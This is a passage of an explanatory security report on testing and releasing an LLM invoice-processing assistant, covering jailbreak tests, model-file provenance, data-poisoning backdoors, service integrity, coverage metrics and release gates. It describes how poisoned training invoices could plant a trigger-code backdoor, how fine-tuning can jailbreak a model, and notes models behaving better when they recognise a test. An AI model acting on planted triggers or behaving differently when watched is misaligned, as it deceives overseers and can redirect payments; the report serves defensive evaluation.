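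A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI lists this awareness among the limits of its alignment tests on GPT-6.2 Astra, and Mowshowitz notes that the model showed more signs of it. The testers should therefore use realistic suppliers and amounts, and avoid names such as "Test Supplier 14".

Further training can also make the vendor's results obsolete. Zhou and colleagues cite an experiment in which training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, was enough to jailbreak it. Even harmless training data weakened its safety. If the company trains its model on old invoices, it has to test the resulting model against attacks, regardless of the results in the vendor's system card for the original.

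### A jailbreak test on a small budget

A small organisation can run a useful attack test, but the results need careful interpretation. Karagjaur tested 100 jailbreak prompts on Mistral Small 3.1 and found that the official safety measure reduced harmful output from 78% of applicable prompts to 70%.

The drop of eight percentage points could be due to chance. If all 100 prompts were applicable and the two runs were independent, the 95% interval for the improvement would be about −4 to +20 points. The data would then be consistent with both a measure that had no effect and one that stopped a quarter of the harmful answers.

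If testers use the same prompts in both runs, they can learn more by counting the prompts whose result changed. Suppose eight changed from harmful to harmless and none changed the other way. If the measure had no effect, a split that uneven would happen less than 1% of the time. If 20 changed to harmless and 12 to harmful, the drop would still be eight points, but that split could easily be chance.

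The high remaining attack success rate is more certain than the size of the improvement. Even with a generous allowance for chance, well over half of the applicable prompts still worked. They came from a public collection, so an attacker wouldn't have needed any skill to find them.

### Are these the files that the company tested?

A model usually consists of several files. The weights take up most of the space, and smaller files specify the model's structure, how to split text into tokens, and how to arrange the instructions and the user's text into a prompt. Some models also include an adapter, which is a small set of extra weights from further training. Someone who edits the prompt file can add an instruction to every request without changing the weights, so the company has to check every file.

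The check starts with provenance, a record of where each file came from, who made it and which earlier model it builds on. Zhou and colleagues point out that datasets, saved models and the software that loads them often come from third parties. An unknown uploader may describe a model as a faster copy of a well-known one, but the model's name doesn't prove that it is.

Comparing hashes, the short fingerprints described earlier, shows whether a file has changed. But if the publisher lists the hash on the download page, an attacker who takes over that page can replace both the file and the hash. A digital signature prevents this. The publisher signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key obtained elsewhere. An attacker who replaces the file can compute a new hash but can't sign it without the secret key.

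A valid signature proves that the holder of the key signed exactly this file, but not that the file is harmless, since a careless publisher can sign a poisoned model. The signature also depends on sound cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in 2026 in algorithms they haven't named, so the company should choose signing software that lets it change algorithms.

After the attack tests, the company can sign the tested files together with the standing instructions and settings. If the live system loads nothing without that signature, nobody can quietly replace the tested model with last month's version. Signing and uploading should be assigned to different people, or one stolen password would be enough to do both.

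### Files that run code

Some model files can run a program as soon as someone opens them, before the model has answered any questions. Pickle, an old format from the Python programming language, stores instructions for rebuilding an object, and these can include commands to read passwords or contact another computer. A newer format called safetensors stores only numbers and a description of how to arrange them, so opening such a file should not run any code from its author.

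Zhou and colleagues cite a scan of the Hugging Face hub, a large public collection of models, that found 91 malicious models and nine malicious scripts for loading datasets. The scan used taint analysis, which follows untrusted data through a program to see whether it reaches a dangerous operation. The count is a lower bound, because the scan could find only the kinds of behaviour it was designed to detect.

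The company can refuse pickle files and any model that needs its author's own code to load. If it has no alternative, it can open the file on an isolated computer with no stored passwords or network connection, convert the weights to safetensors, and keep only the converted copy. The conversion removes the code but not anything harmful that the model learned in training.

### Parts lists, known flaws and stolen weights

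A bill of materials lists the components of a piece of software and their versions. For the assistant, it would include the base model, the adapter, the training datasets and the software libraries. It is mainly useful later, when someone discovers a flaw in a library and the company can look up within minutes whether the assistant uses it.

Programs can automatically compare the list of components with public databases of known flaws. The software that loads models is worth checking too. PyTorch, a widely used library for building models, has a restricted loading mode meant to block hidden code, but in 2025 researchers reported that attackers could get around it in older versions. A company that relied on that mode without checking its version would have been exposed. A clean result means only that no listed component has a published flaw, so the check can miss a library that criminals tampered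 with recently.

For a commercial model, the list may also have a large gap, because the vendor can name its libraries but rarely discloses every source of its training data. The company should record that gap as "unknown" so that nobody later takes an empty field to mean there were no problems.

The company also has to protect the weights from theft as well as alteration. A thief could query the stolen model without limit, and weights trained on invoices may contain suppliers' personal data. After an internal security incident, OpenAI tightened protection of its Astra models with encryption and stricter access controls on saved copies. A tester can check similar measures by trying to copy the weights from an ordinary staff account and by searching backups and shared drives for forgotten copies.

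Disk encryption doesn't protect a model's weights while the model is running, because the processor needs to read them. Some newer chips can keep a protected area of memory that even the computer's administrator can't read. According to Zhou and colleagues, this adds less than 7% overhead for most queries to a language model on one recent generation of Nvidia chips. This protection has known weaknesses, such as attacks that use timing to work out secrets, and it doesn't stop someone from using the model's answers to copy it.

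### Backdoors

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a certain trigger. An attacker can create one by poisoning training data. For example, someone with access to the company's training invoices could add a few dozen in which a particular eight-character reference code always appears with one bank account. The trained assistant might read every ordinary invoice correctly but choose that account whenever the code appears.

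Ordinary tests are unlikely to find the trigger. With 26 letters and ten digits there are about 2.8 trillion possible codes, so testing a million random ones would almost certainly miss it. Hashes and signatures don't help either, because the file is exactly the one training produced.

Poisoning can happen long before a company gets the model. Zhou and colleagues cite attacks on the examples that teach a model to follow instructions and on the human ratings that teach it which answers people prefer. Attackers could also poison collections of web data by buying expired domains that the collections still point to. In one experiment, backdoors that researchers planted survived standard safety training, so a vendor's later work on a model may not remove a backdoor.

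Testers can look for backdoors in both the data and the model. They can search the data for groups of near-identical records or for an account number that doesn't match its supplier. They can also have a program search for a short piece of text that changes the model's output on many different invoices, or look for inputs that produce unusual activations. These methods work best when the trigger is short and fixed and the testers know what harmful output to look for. A trigger that depends on a combination of ordinary features, such as a certain supplier and a certain date, is much harder to find.

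In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that a dishonest trainer can plant some backdoors that no efficient test can detect. In their main construction, the trainer keeps a secret key, and the model changes its output only if the input carries a valid digital signature hidden in small alterations. A tester who can only query the model would in effect have to forge a signature to find such an input. If secure signatures exist, the tester cannot distinguish the backdoored model from the clean one with any practical number of queries.

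That proof covers any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, if the tester sees only its outputs. The researchers also proved a stronger result that holds even if the tester can inspect the weights and training data, but only for certain simple models with randomly drawn components. They didn't show that anyone has hidden such a backdoor in a commercial language model. Their result rules out a test that could certify every model as clean, but scans can still find many cruder backdoors.

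Even an undetected backdoor of this kind would have no effect if the payment software took account numbers only from the register. The company can also make a backdoor harder to plant by recording who added each training invoice and having a second person approve changes to the data.

### What a customer who rents the model can check

A company that uses a model through its vendor's interface can still test its own assistant by attacking it, but it has no model files to check. It therefore depends on service integrity, which means the vendor must serve the contracted model and bill accurately for its use. Zhou and colleagues' full definition also requires that the files the service loads run no code beyond the declared computation.

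The condition on the model allows small differences caused by hardware or by processing requests in batches. The condition on billing is:

c(S, x) = π(τ_S(x))

Here S is the service, x is the customer's input, τ_S(x) is the number of tokens the service actually used, π is the published price, and c(S, x) is the amount charged.

Suppose the price is €20 per million output tokens. The assistant writes 200 visible tokens about an invoice after 4,000 hidden tokens of reasoning, so the correct charge is €0.084. If the vendor reports 6,200 tokens, the company pays €0.124. The difference is only €40 a month for 1,000 invoices, but a vendor with many customers could make a lot of money this way. The company can count the visible tokens but not the hidden ones, which often outnumber them by more than ten to one. If the service really did generate 2,000 needless tokens, the bill would be correct, but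 the service would breach the condition on the model, because the definition counts hidden reasoning as part of the output.

A customer can test for a substituted model if the original weights are public. It sends the same prompts several times to the service and to a trusted copy, then checks whether answers differ more between the two sources than within each one. In mid-2024, researchers compared 31 services based on four of Meta's Llama models with the published weights, and 11 gave measurably different answers. The differences could come from fraud or from a vendor compressing the weights to save memory, and a customer would want to know about either. With about ten answers per prompt, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting a real change, so a single result showing no difference doesn't rule one out.

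When a model's weights are secret, a customer can compare the service's answers only with the answers it gave earlier. The company could save the answers to 200 old invoices on the day it finishes its attack tests, then send the same invoices every week. If the answers clearly changed, it would have reason to contact the vendor and repeat the attack tests. This check reveals drift, but it would miss a wrong model supplied from the first day, because the answers would stay the same.

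Zhou and colleagues describe stronger checks, all of which need the vendor's help. One system records fingerprints of the model's internal calculations, so that a verifier can detect a changed model or prompt. Another commits the vendor to a record of hidden tokens that an auditor can check, and detects up to 94.7% of false reports. A third produces a mathematical proof that the model ran correctly, but this takes up to 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters. A mid-sized company probably can't demand any of these checks on its own, but a large customer or a group of buyers might be able to.

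The company can learn a little about a vendor's confidentiality from outside. Vendors often save processed text to answer repeated prompts faster. In an audit of 17 commercial providers in late 2024, eight did this, and seven of those reused the saved text across customers, which can let one customer guess another's prompt from the response time. The company can test for this by sending a prompt from one of its own accounts and checking whether the same prompt then gets a faster response from a second account.

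If the bill rises, the company should investigate before accusing the vendor. Zhou and colleagues cite an attack in which planted puzzles made reasoning models produce much longer reasoning but the same answers, slowing them by up to 46 times. The company should therefore log the reported token count for each invoice. If a few invoices account for most of the increase, it should resend them to the test copy with any suspicious text removed to see whether the cost drops. If the increase is spread evenly across all invoices, a change in the vendor's model or in how it counts tokens is more likely.

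## What does a count of fulfilled security requirements show?

After testing for leaks, attacking a copy of the assistant and checking its files, the company has a result for each requirement on a long list. A board that has to choose between three vendors may want a single number instead. The simplest is coverage, the percentage of requirements fulfilled. An assistant that fulfils 14 of 20 requirements has a coverage of 70%. An assessor can calculate this quickly from a vendor's documents without running any attacks, which also makes the figure easy to misread.

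### From documents to two scores

Ekeh has turned this idea into a method with five steps:

1. The assessor reads the system's documentation and matches what it describes to an asset model. This is a diagram of the parts an AI system usually has and the data they support.
2. The assessor checks the system as it stands against a list of security requirements and a list of functional requirements, which cover what the system should do, such as deploying a model or validating input data.
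3. The assessor analyses the threats to the system and chooses controls against them.
4. The assessor checks the system against both lists again, this time with the chosen controls included.
5. The assessor reports functional coverage (FC) and security coverage (SC) together as "trustworthiness coverage" (TC).

Ekeh calls the result a weighted combination of the two scores, but the formula is a pair with no weights:

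TC = (FC, SC)

Reporting functional and security coverage separately is more useful than combining them into a weighted score. With weights of 0.4 for functional coverage and 0.6 for security coverage, a system with 80% functional and 20% security coverage would score 44%, and so would one with 20% functional and 60% security coverage. A buyer who received only the 44% couldn't tell which system it described.

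### Eight systems before and after

Ekeh tried the method on eight systems based on language models and sorted each score into one of three bands: below 40%, from 40% to just under 61%, and 61% or more.

| Systems | Functional coverage, before and after | Security coverage before | Security coverage after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplex, Mistral AI, Pythia | 61% or more | Below 40% | 61% or more |
| Baseline T5, Llama 3.2, Llama 3.3, Qwen3 | 40% to just under 61% | Below 40% | 61% or more |
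| OpenELM | Below 40% (38.2% before) | Below 40% | 61% or more |

(Ekeh's results chart has "Llama-2.2" where the text has Llama 3.3, probably a slip.)

The scores don't support Ekeh's conclusions that security was insufficient in all eight systems and that the method improved it substantially. The first set of scores depends on what the developers chose to publish, and the second describes controls that Ekeh proposed.

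### A missing document is not a missing control

A developer may encrypt its model's weights and screen every input without publishing anything about either. Karagjaur, who mapped a similar asset model onto Mistral Small 3.1, found that the documentation didn't describe how the system was built or which countermeasures it had. Six of the seven system assets matched fully, and the training system got half a point because Mistral had published little about it, giving a "completeness score" of 0.93 (6.5 / 7). This score measures only how well the diagram fits the product, not how secure the product is.

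Some controls are also the responsibility of someone other than the model's developer. Anyone can download and run Llama 3.3, and Meta's documentation can't show whether a particular company screens the inputs. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) therefore treats organisations that create models for others to build on as a separate role. A low score for a model's documents is weak evidence about the systems that use the model.

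An assessor can show how much is unknown by reporting coverage as a range. Suppose a vendor's documents show that its assistant fulfils 7 of 20 requirements and fails 3, and contain nothing about the other 10. Coverage is 35% if the assessor counts all 10 unknowns as failures and 85% if the assistant fulfils them all, so the range runs from Ekeh's lowest band to the highest.

Counting unknowns as failures can still be sensible for a buyer, who has no reason to rely on a control without evidence that it exists. But the next step should be to ask the vendor for that evidence, since the buyer might otherwise pay for a control it already has. One idea in Ekeh's later plans is to automatically disable a model that scores low on controls against poisoning. Counting unknowns separately would matter even more if this succeeded, because a gap in the documentation could otherwise shut down a well-protected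 system.

### Controls that exist only in the plan

The second set of scores would probably have been higher whatever the eight systems were like, because Ekeh chose controls to deal with the threats and then checked the improved designs against the same security requirements. Any system can reach the top band this way if the assessor adds enough controls to its design. Ekeh reports no test of the controls in a running system, so the rise from the lowest band to the highest shows that the proposed controls match the listed requirements. This is useful for planning, but it doesn't measure an improvement in security.

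The unchanged functional coverage also does not show that the controls would leave the systems as useful as before. The functional list covers whether a system can do something, such as validate input, but not how well it does it. An invoice assistant that stopped at every mention of a bank account would be useless, but it could still meet the requirement to validate input.

A security control may do little even when it is built and switched on. In Karagjaur's jailbreak test, Mistral's official safety measure reduced the number of successful prompts only from 57 to 51, but a count of fulfilled requirements could still include it.

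Pearson IT Certification's *Security Metrics Development and Implementation Based on NIST Directives* sets out an older distinction that helps here. An organisation can measure whether it has implemented a control, what results the control achieves, and how security events affect the business. For the invoice assistant's input screen, these measures might be:

- the share of incoming invoices that pass through the screen
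- the share of planted instructions that it flags
- the amount of money lost to redirected payments.

Coverage belongs to the first kind, and when the assessor works only from documents, it measures what the vendor claims to have implemented. Shukla, Wen and Katt (2025) make a similar distinction in *AI Security Assurance*, calculating one metric from the requirements and another from threat analysis and security testing. A system could therefore do well on the requirements metric and badly on the other. Their framework is still conceptual, and they have not yet tried it on real systems.

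### Nine published assistants

The Tartu group has also scored designs from research papers. Organisations have begun to use language-model assistants to gather information for security assessments, so Ekeh and colleagues searched for such assistants described in 2025. They found 286 records, excluded 276 after reading the abstracts, and kept nine papers after a quality check. None of the nine designs fully met any security requirement.

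Judging by the slides that accompany the review, a typical design fully met two or three functional requirements, partly met six or seven and failed three. It partly met two or three security requirements and failed eleven or twelve. The slides describe functional coverage as "mostly partial", while Ekeh and colleagues call it "strong" in their abstract. Both are defensible, because the score depends on how much a partly met requirement counts.

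| Credit for a partly met requirement | Functional: 3 met, 6 partly met, 3 failed | Security: 0 met, 3 partly met, 11 failed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 0% |
| Half | 50% | 11% |
| Full | 75% | 21% |

On Ekeh's scale, the functional results could fall in any of the three bands depending on how generous the assessor is, but the security results fall in the lowest band even under the most generous assessment. The security finding is therefore much more robust.

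This finding still describes only papers, and researchers who want to show that an assistant works may leave out access control because they tested a prototype on their own computers. But a larger survey, *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), suggests that missing safeguards are common. In the 100 papers it covers, 95% of the systems could operate fully autonomously, while only 13% had a guardrail layer and 13% had any point for human review. Both reviews looked at designs on paper, so neither shows how many of these systems an attacker could break.

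The type of deployment also affects the count. Most of the nine assistants send at least some text to a model run by an outside vendor, and Ekeh and colleagues point out that this limits which controls a designer can implement. A company that rents a model can't encrypt the vendor's copy of the weights. If the company keeps that requirement, it needs evidence from the vendor. Removing the requirement raises coverage without any change in security.

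### Rating controls from project files

*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no count with a rating from 0 to 3 for each control. An assessor assigns the ratings using written definitions. For limits on requests, 0 means no limit, 1 a fixed limit, 2 a separate limit for each customer and 3 a limit that adapts. The assessor may use only certain files as evidence, so someone else can check the rating against the same files.

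A program then works out how feasible each attack technique is. It takes the techniques and the measures against them, called mitigations, from MITRE's ATLAS catalogue. Huang and colleagues decided which controls count towards each mitigation. Some are mandatory, and others can stand in for one another:

strength of a mitigation = min(weakest mandatory control, strongest substitute)

If two mandatory controls are rated 3 and 0, their strength is 0, not the average of 1.5. For each attack technique, the team also separated core mitigations, which directly block the attack, from optional ones. Limits on access and the number of requests would be core mitigations against copying a model through queries, while monitoring would be optional.

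| Feasibility of the attack | Condition |
|---|---|
| 3 (highest) | At least one core mitigation has strength 0 |
| 2 | No core mitigation is at 0, but one is at 1 or an optional one is at 0 |
| 1 | All core mitigations are at 2 or more, but one is at 2 or an optional one is at 1 |
| 0 (lowest) | All core mitigations are at 3, and all optional ones at 2 or more |

Rules like these can contain mistakes that a few trial runs won't reveal. Fifteen controls with four possible ratings each allow about a billion combinations, so Huang and colleagues used a solver, a program that searches for a combination that breaks a stated property or proves that none exists. One property was monotonicity, meaning that strengthening a control never makes an attack look more feasible. Without this property, a company could improve its score by weakening its security. The team also proved that every combination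 produces a result between 0 and 3 and that the program applies the rules in the right order, and all 302 checks succeeded.

These proofs show that the program follows its rules consistently, but not that the rules describe real attacks. If someone had listed disk encryption as the core defence against prompt injection, the program would still pass all 302 checks.

### Why the worst case did not improve

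Huang and colleagues assessed five public software projects. They used only the 15 of their 62 controls that leave evidence in public code, and scored a control as 0 if the files contained no evidence of it. For each of 54 techniques, they multiplied feasibility by impact, then added up the products. Since public code doesn't show how much damage an attack would do, they set every impact to 2 on a scale from 0 to 3. The highest possible total was 54 × 3 × 2 = 324.

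They then changed the ratings of eight controls to 3, without changing the controls themselves, and ran the program again. KServe, which runs AI models on an organisation's servers, had the lowest total of the five projects. Cassava Example, a sample project for classifying cassava leaves, had the highest.

| Project | Total before | Total after | Techniques at feasibility 3, before | Techniques at feasibility 3, after | Worst single technique, before and after |
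|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KServe | 198 | 184 | 19 | 19 | 6 |
| Cassava Example | 324 | 266 | 54 | 43 | 6 |

Cassava Example started at the maximum because it scored 0 on all 15 controls, as one might expect of a demonstration not meant to be secure. Its total fell by 18%, while KServe's fell by 7%. KServe's whole reduction came from seven techniques that were already hard, which moved from feasibility 1 to 0. The 19 easiest techniques stayed as feasible as before.

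The worst case remained at 6 (3 × 2) because a single technique at feasibility 3 keeps it there. The eight strengthened controls included vulnerability scanning, fixed software versions and incident plans, but not access control, request limits or abuse detection. If a technique's core mitigation was missing and depended on one of these last three, the other improvements couldn't lower the technique's feasibility. The worst case was unchanged in all five projects.

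Like Ekeh's second set of scores, these totals describe controls that existed only on paper. But Huang and colleagues also built two controls, an automatic bill of materials and a scan of the code for security flaws. They added both to copies of KServe and vLLM, another program for running models. In each project, one technique moved from feasibility 1 to 0, which would lower KServe's total from 198 to 196. Only the drop to 196 is based on working software, though comparing it with the drop to 184 isn't quite fair, since the team built two controls and had strengthened eight on paper.

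Even with a fixed program, the assessment depends on judgement, because a person still rates the controls. When two assessors rated KServe and vLLM independently, they gave the same rating in 18 of 30 cases and differed by more than one level only once. Huang and colleagues consider that reasonably consistent. But in seven of the twelve disagreements, only one assessor gave a 0. Under these rules, a 0 can raise an attack directly to the highest feasibility, so a one-level difference can greatly change the result.

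The choice of rules can matter even more. When Huang and colleagues made every control mandatory, all five projects scored 324 both before and after the improvements. Under such strict rules, a company's score would not improve until it had fixed almost every problem.

### Nine requirements out of ten

Suppose the company scores its invoice assistant on ten requirements. It meets nine of them, because it encrypts the weights, loads only signed files, scans its software libraries, keeps logs, limits requests, caps spending, screens inputs, has removed personal data from the training invoices and has rehearsed its response to an incident. The tenth requirement is that text in an email can't change the account number in a payment. The company fails this one because the payment software accepts whatever account number the model writes.

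The assistant's coverage is 90%, well inside Ekeh's top band. If fraudsters send 50 poisoned invoices a year, one in ten succeeds and each success costs €20,000, the company loses €100,000 a year, fifty times the €2,000 it was prepared to accept. A second assistant fulfils only four requirements, a coverage of 40%, but one of them is the tenth, so the company would lose nothing to this attack. The second assistant may have other serious faults, but a company worried mainly about stolen payments should prefer it.

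Giving the payment requirement more weight is an obvious remedy. If it counts w times as much as each of the others, the first assistant scores:

9 / (9 + w)

With a weight of 5, the assistant still scores 64% and stays in the top band. The weight would have to be 14 to bring the score below 40%, but an assistant that fulfilled only the payment requirement would then score 61% (14 / 23). Good results elsewhere can make up for a serious flaw unless the weight is so large that the other requirements hardly count. Huang and colleagues' rule for core mitigations handles this case better, because a missing core control keeps the attack at the highest feasibility regardless of the company's other measures. Their total, however, would hide the flaw again, because it combines this attack with dozens of others.

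The length of the list also affects the score. If nobody had thought of the payment requirement, the same assistant would have fulfilled nine out of nine, or 100%. A company could easily miss that requirement if it took its list from Karagjaur's table of threats to input data, which has no row for indirect injection. A company could also split the requirement for logs into three and report 11 out of 12, or 92%.

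Counting fulfilled requirements also treats them as independent. Taking account numbers from the supplier register protects payments only while the register is correct. If an outsider can edit the register, the count records one failed requirement, but the control behind another has stopped working too. In *Patterns for Semi-Automated Trustworthiness Risk Assessment of AI Systems in Cyber-Physical Environments*, Senior and Taylor extend Spyderisk, a tool that traces such chains. The user draws the system, and the program finds threats that fit its parts and works out which further threats each could cause. It raises the likelihoods of those further threats accordingly and repeats the calculation until no likelihood rises. Their first additions for AI concentrate on accuracy and fairness, so an assessor would still have to work out many of the links in an invoice assistant by hand.

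### What coverage is good for

Coverage works best as a way to find gaps. Zeltser and Yu, in *AI Defense Matrix*, arrange security controls in a grid, with a row for each kind of asset and columns for governing, identifying, protecting, detecting, responding and recovering. They intend it for finding gaps, assigning owners and choosing controls. If the company added a row for its supplier register, it might find permissions under "protect" but nothing under "detect". Nobody would notice a changed account number until a supplier complained about an unpaid bill. The company could learn what to fix from the empty cell, but not from a drop in coverage from 90% to 88%.

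The company can also use the list to plan its tests, provided that it records what kind of evidence it has for each requirement. For a list of 20, the record might look like this:

| Evidence | Number of requirements | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant passed a test | 5 | Repeat the test after major changes |
| Someone has inspected the control but not tested it | 6 | Test it, starting with the costliest possible failure |
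| The vendor states that the control exists | 4 | Ask for evidence |
| No information | 3 | Ask the vendor or inspect the system |
| The assistant failed a test | 2 | Fix the fault and test again |

Counting every control that somebody has claimed or inspected gives 75% coverage, while counting only those that passed a test gives 25%. The company could report both figures, as long as it also names the two failures.

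*Measurement Guide for Information Security Volume 1*, by Schroeder, Trinh and Pillitteri, gives NIST's current guidance on developing measures of whether existing controls are adequate. The company could use it to choose tests for the six it has only inspected. The company can also track its coverage from month to month if the list of requirements and the scoring rules stay the same. When it adds a requirement after a new kind of attack, coverage may fall from 75% to 71% (15 / 21) even though the assistant is no weaker. The company should then recalculate the earlier figures with the new list, or managers will have a reason to resist adding requirements.

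## How do test results become a release decision?

After testing, someone has to decide whether the invoice assistant may prepare real payments. That person is usually a manager who ran none of the tests. Good evidence won't help if the manager can't follow it, or receives only a total score that hides the worst failure.

### Why a bank's approvers couldn't read the evidence

Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues (2026), in *VERA*, describe this problem at BNP Paribas, a large French bank where most of them work. Engineers there test language models, model owners and business managers approve them, and compliance or risk staff supervise the process. The engineers ran the tests by typing commands and brought a summary slide to the review meeting, where nobody could see which results the numbers came from. When one reviewer asked which tests had given a model 0.50 for disclosing that it is an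 AI, someone had to search a 209-line log for ten of the model's replies.

Staff also wrote the release documents after the tests. If the engineers then repeated a test, the documents might no longer match the latest results.

The team built the VERA dashboard to solve these problems. A reviewer picks a model in a web browser, starts the tests and gets a score between 0 and 1 for each requirement. The 18 technical requirements come from COMPL-AI, an independent project that derived them from the EU's AI Act but is not an official test of compliance. Public benchmarks can measure 12 of them. For the other six, VERA collects reviews by named people, written declarations and a record of the electricity the test run used. Each exported result is labelled with the run that produced it.

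Four of the measured requirements feed into a total called the Trust Factor.

| Requirement | What the score is based on | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber resilience | AdvBench and DecodingTrust, two public collections that include harmful requests and attacks | 0.35 |
| Toxicity | Prompts that tend to draw out offensive text, and questions about common misconceptions | 0.25 |
| Privacy | A scan of invented banking documents for personal data | 0.20 |
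| Robustness | Exam questions with altered wording | 0.20 |

A reviewer can open any score to see the benchmarks behind it and one of the model's answers. These details are worth checking because a requirement's tests can cover less than its name suggests. Neither collection behind the cyber resilience score concentrates on instructions planted in documents, so a high score would be little evidence that the model can resist poisoned invoices. The privacy score doesn't depend on the model, since the scan reads only the documents.

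### Does the dashboard help?

Quériaux and colleagues had ten people answer six factual questions from the raw result files, such as which requirement had scored worst, and then six similar questions with the dashboard. Correct answers rose from 27 of 60 to 42 of 60. The median time per question fell from 56 seconds to 30.

The gain in accuracy is the firmer result, because seven people did better with the dashboard and nobody did worse. Three people were slower with it, and a time difference this large would appear by chance about 6% of the time (p = 0.064). Everyone used the raw files first, so practice may explain part of both improvements. The dashboard's links also opened a page already filtered to the right requirement, which saved some searching.

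Nine of the ten participants were AI researchers, not the managers or compliance staff who need the dashboard most. Participants still got 18 of 60 answers wrong when using the dashboard. They were worse at counting how many benchmarks the engineers had run with the dashboard than with the log, because the dashboard groups benchmarks by requirement while the log lists them one by one. Participants only had to read the results, not approve or reject a model, so it's still unknown whether VERA leads to better decisions.

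### How a total can hide a failure

With c for cyber resilience, t for toxicity, p for privacy and r for robustness, the Trust Factor T is a weighted mean:

T = 0.35c + 0.25t + 0.20p + 0.20r

Higher scores are better on every measure, so a high toxicity score means little toxic output. VERA multiplies the total by 100 for display and sorts results into three bands, divided at 0.40 and 0.70.

Suppose an assistant scores 0.35 for cyber resilience, 0.95 for toxicity, 0.90 for privacy and 0.85 for robustness:

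T = 0.1225 + 0.2375 + 0.18 + 0.17 = 0.71

The total is in the top band, although cyber resilience, the most heavily weighted requirement, is in the bottom band. An assistant with perfect scores on the other three requirements could reach the top band with a cyber resilience score of only 0.15.

Leaving out a test can raise the total even more, because VERA spreads the weights over whichever of the four requirements a run covers. If the engineers skipped cyber resilience in this example, the total would rise from 0.71 to 0.90 (0.5875 / 0.65).

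Quériaux and colleagues' own runs show the same effect in a milder form. Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 all scored below 0.40 for cyber resilience, but their totals of 66.4, 58.9 and 66.4 out of 100 put them in the middle band. All four models in the trial scored 0.728 for privacy, because the scan read the same documents each time, and 1.000 for robustness, because a simpler check had replaced the usual test. Together, those two scores added the same amount, about 35 points, to every model's total.

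The team replies that the Trust Factor is "a navigational summary rather than a verdict". VERA lists failed requirements first and marks substitute checks, so a reviewer who looked below the total of 0.71 would find cyber resilience at the top of the table. That is a fair defence of the dashboard, but it doesn't protect a manager who receives only the total, which is easy to copy onto a slide.

### A mean or a minimum?

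Any weighted mean lets good results make up for bad ones, as a count of fulfilled requirements does. The alternative is to set a minimum for each requirement and release the assistant only if it meets them all:

sᵢ ≥ mᵢ for every requirement i

Here sᵢ is the score and mᵢ is the minimum. The invented scores below show how the two rules can give different results when every minimum is 0.60.

| Assistant | Cyber resilience | Toxicity | Privacy | Robustness | Weighted mean | Meets every minimum? |
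|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.71 | No |
| B | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.68 | Yes |
| C | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.77 | No |

Assistant B has the lowest mean score but is the only one without a serious weakness. Rejecting Assistant C seems harsh, though, because offensive language is a minor concern in software that prepares payments. If the company lowered the toxicity minimum to 0.50, C would pass, and the company would probably prefer it to B. The company should therefore choose minimums as carefully as weights, and set them before it sees the scores.

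Minimums also make it more likely that a good assistant is rejected by chance. If an assistant meets 20 requirements but each test has a 5% chance of failing it by accident, it has a 64% chance of failing at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰), assuming the tests are independent. The company can reduce this risk by using larger tests and by setting strict minimums only for requirements whose failure would cause serious harm. It can then use the mean to choose among the assistants that pass.

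### What 121 models show about averages

A model that does well in one area does not always do well in the others, which makes it harder to turn test results into a release decision. Deniz and colleagues ran 46 tests on 121 models, sorted the results into nine areas and averaged them. Some areas are correlated, such as resistance to altered wording and resistance to unfamiliar styles of text. Privacy is only weakly correlated with most of the others. Its correlations with the other eight areas have an average size of 0.13, and a correlation of that size accounts for less than 2% of the differences between models. The main exception is a moderate correlation with the refusal of harmful requests (0.38).

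A model's overall score can rise while its privacy score gets much worse. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, the overall score rose by 3.8 points and the privacy score fell by 21.7. A buyer who compared only the overall scores would have missed that drop. The model tested as GPT-5 was actually GPT-5 mini, so its smaller size may explain part of the drop. OpenAI has since replaced both models.

The table shows the effect of requiring published scores of at least 75 for both privacy and resistance to jailbreaks. The threshold of 75 was chosen for this report only as an illustration.

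| Model | Overall | Privacy | Jailbreak resistance | At least 75 in both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (mini) | 81.8 | 69.4 | 90.2 | No |
| Gemini 3 (Flash) | 80.6 | 65.1 | 70.3 | No |
| Gemma 4 31B | 80.0 | 69.6 | 73.6 | No |
| Claude 4.5 (Haiku) | 80.0 | 78.7 | 98.5 | Yes |
| gpt-oss-120B | 78.7 | 76.9 | 91.9 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 78.0 | 91.1 | 51.4 | No |

Of the 20 models with the highest averages, only the two marked "Yes" pass. The three at the top all fail.

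Changing the weights leaves most of the ranking intact but can change which model comes first. Deniz and colleagues recalculated the ranking with 10,000 random sets of weights. On average, about 89% of pairs of models stayed in the same order as with equal weights (a Kendall's τ of 0.775), but eight different models came first at least once. GPT-4o ranked first of 15 with weights meant for research use and fourteenth with weights meant for a coding assistant. A manager who chooses the weights after seeing the scores can therefore often choose which model ranks first.

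### Who may approve a release?

A release gate is a point at which a model may go into wider use only if it meets stated conditions. The company could have the security manager confirm the results and the head of finance sign the release, since the finance department would bear the loss from a stolen payment. The project leader shouldn't sign, because a delay would count against them. BNP Paribas also has different people do the testing, approval and supervision.

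The person who signs also needs a way to handle a failed requirement that isn't serious enough to stop the release. Suppose the input screen catches 60% of polite notices of new bank details, but the requirement is 80%. The payment software takes account numbers only from the register, so a missed notice can't redirect a payment, though it might lead the assistant to write a misleading comment for the accounts staff. The head of finance could approve an exception for 90 days. The record should name the failed requirement, the control that makes up for it and the remaining risk, and state that the exception ends at once if the assistant gains permission to edit the register.

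Some failures should block release without exception. If doctored invoices can change the account number in a payment, the assistant shouldn't go live, however urgently the department wants it. The company also can't accept every risk on its own. It may accept a loss of its own money, but if the assistant leaks the translator's phone number, she is harmed without having agreed to the risk. A manager's approval doesn't remove the company's legal duties to her.

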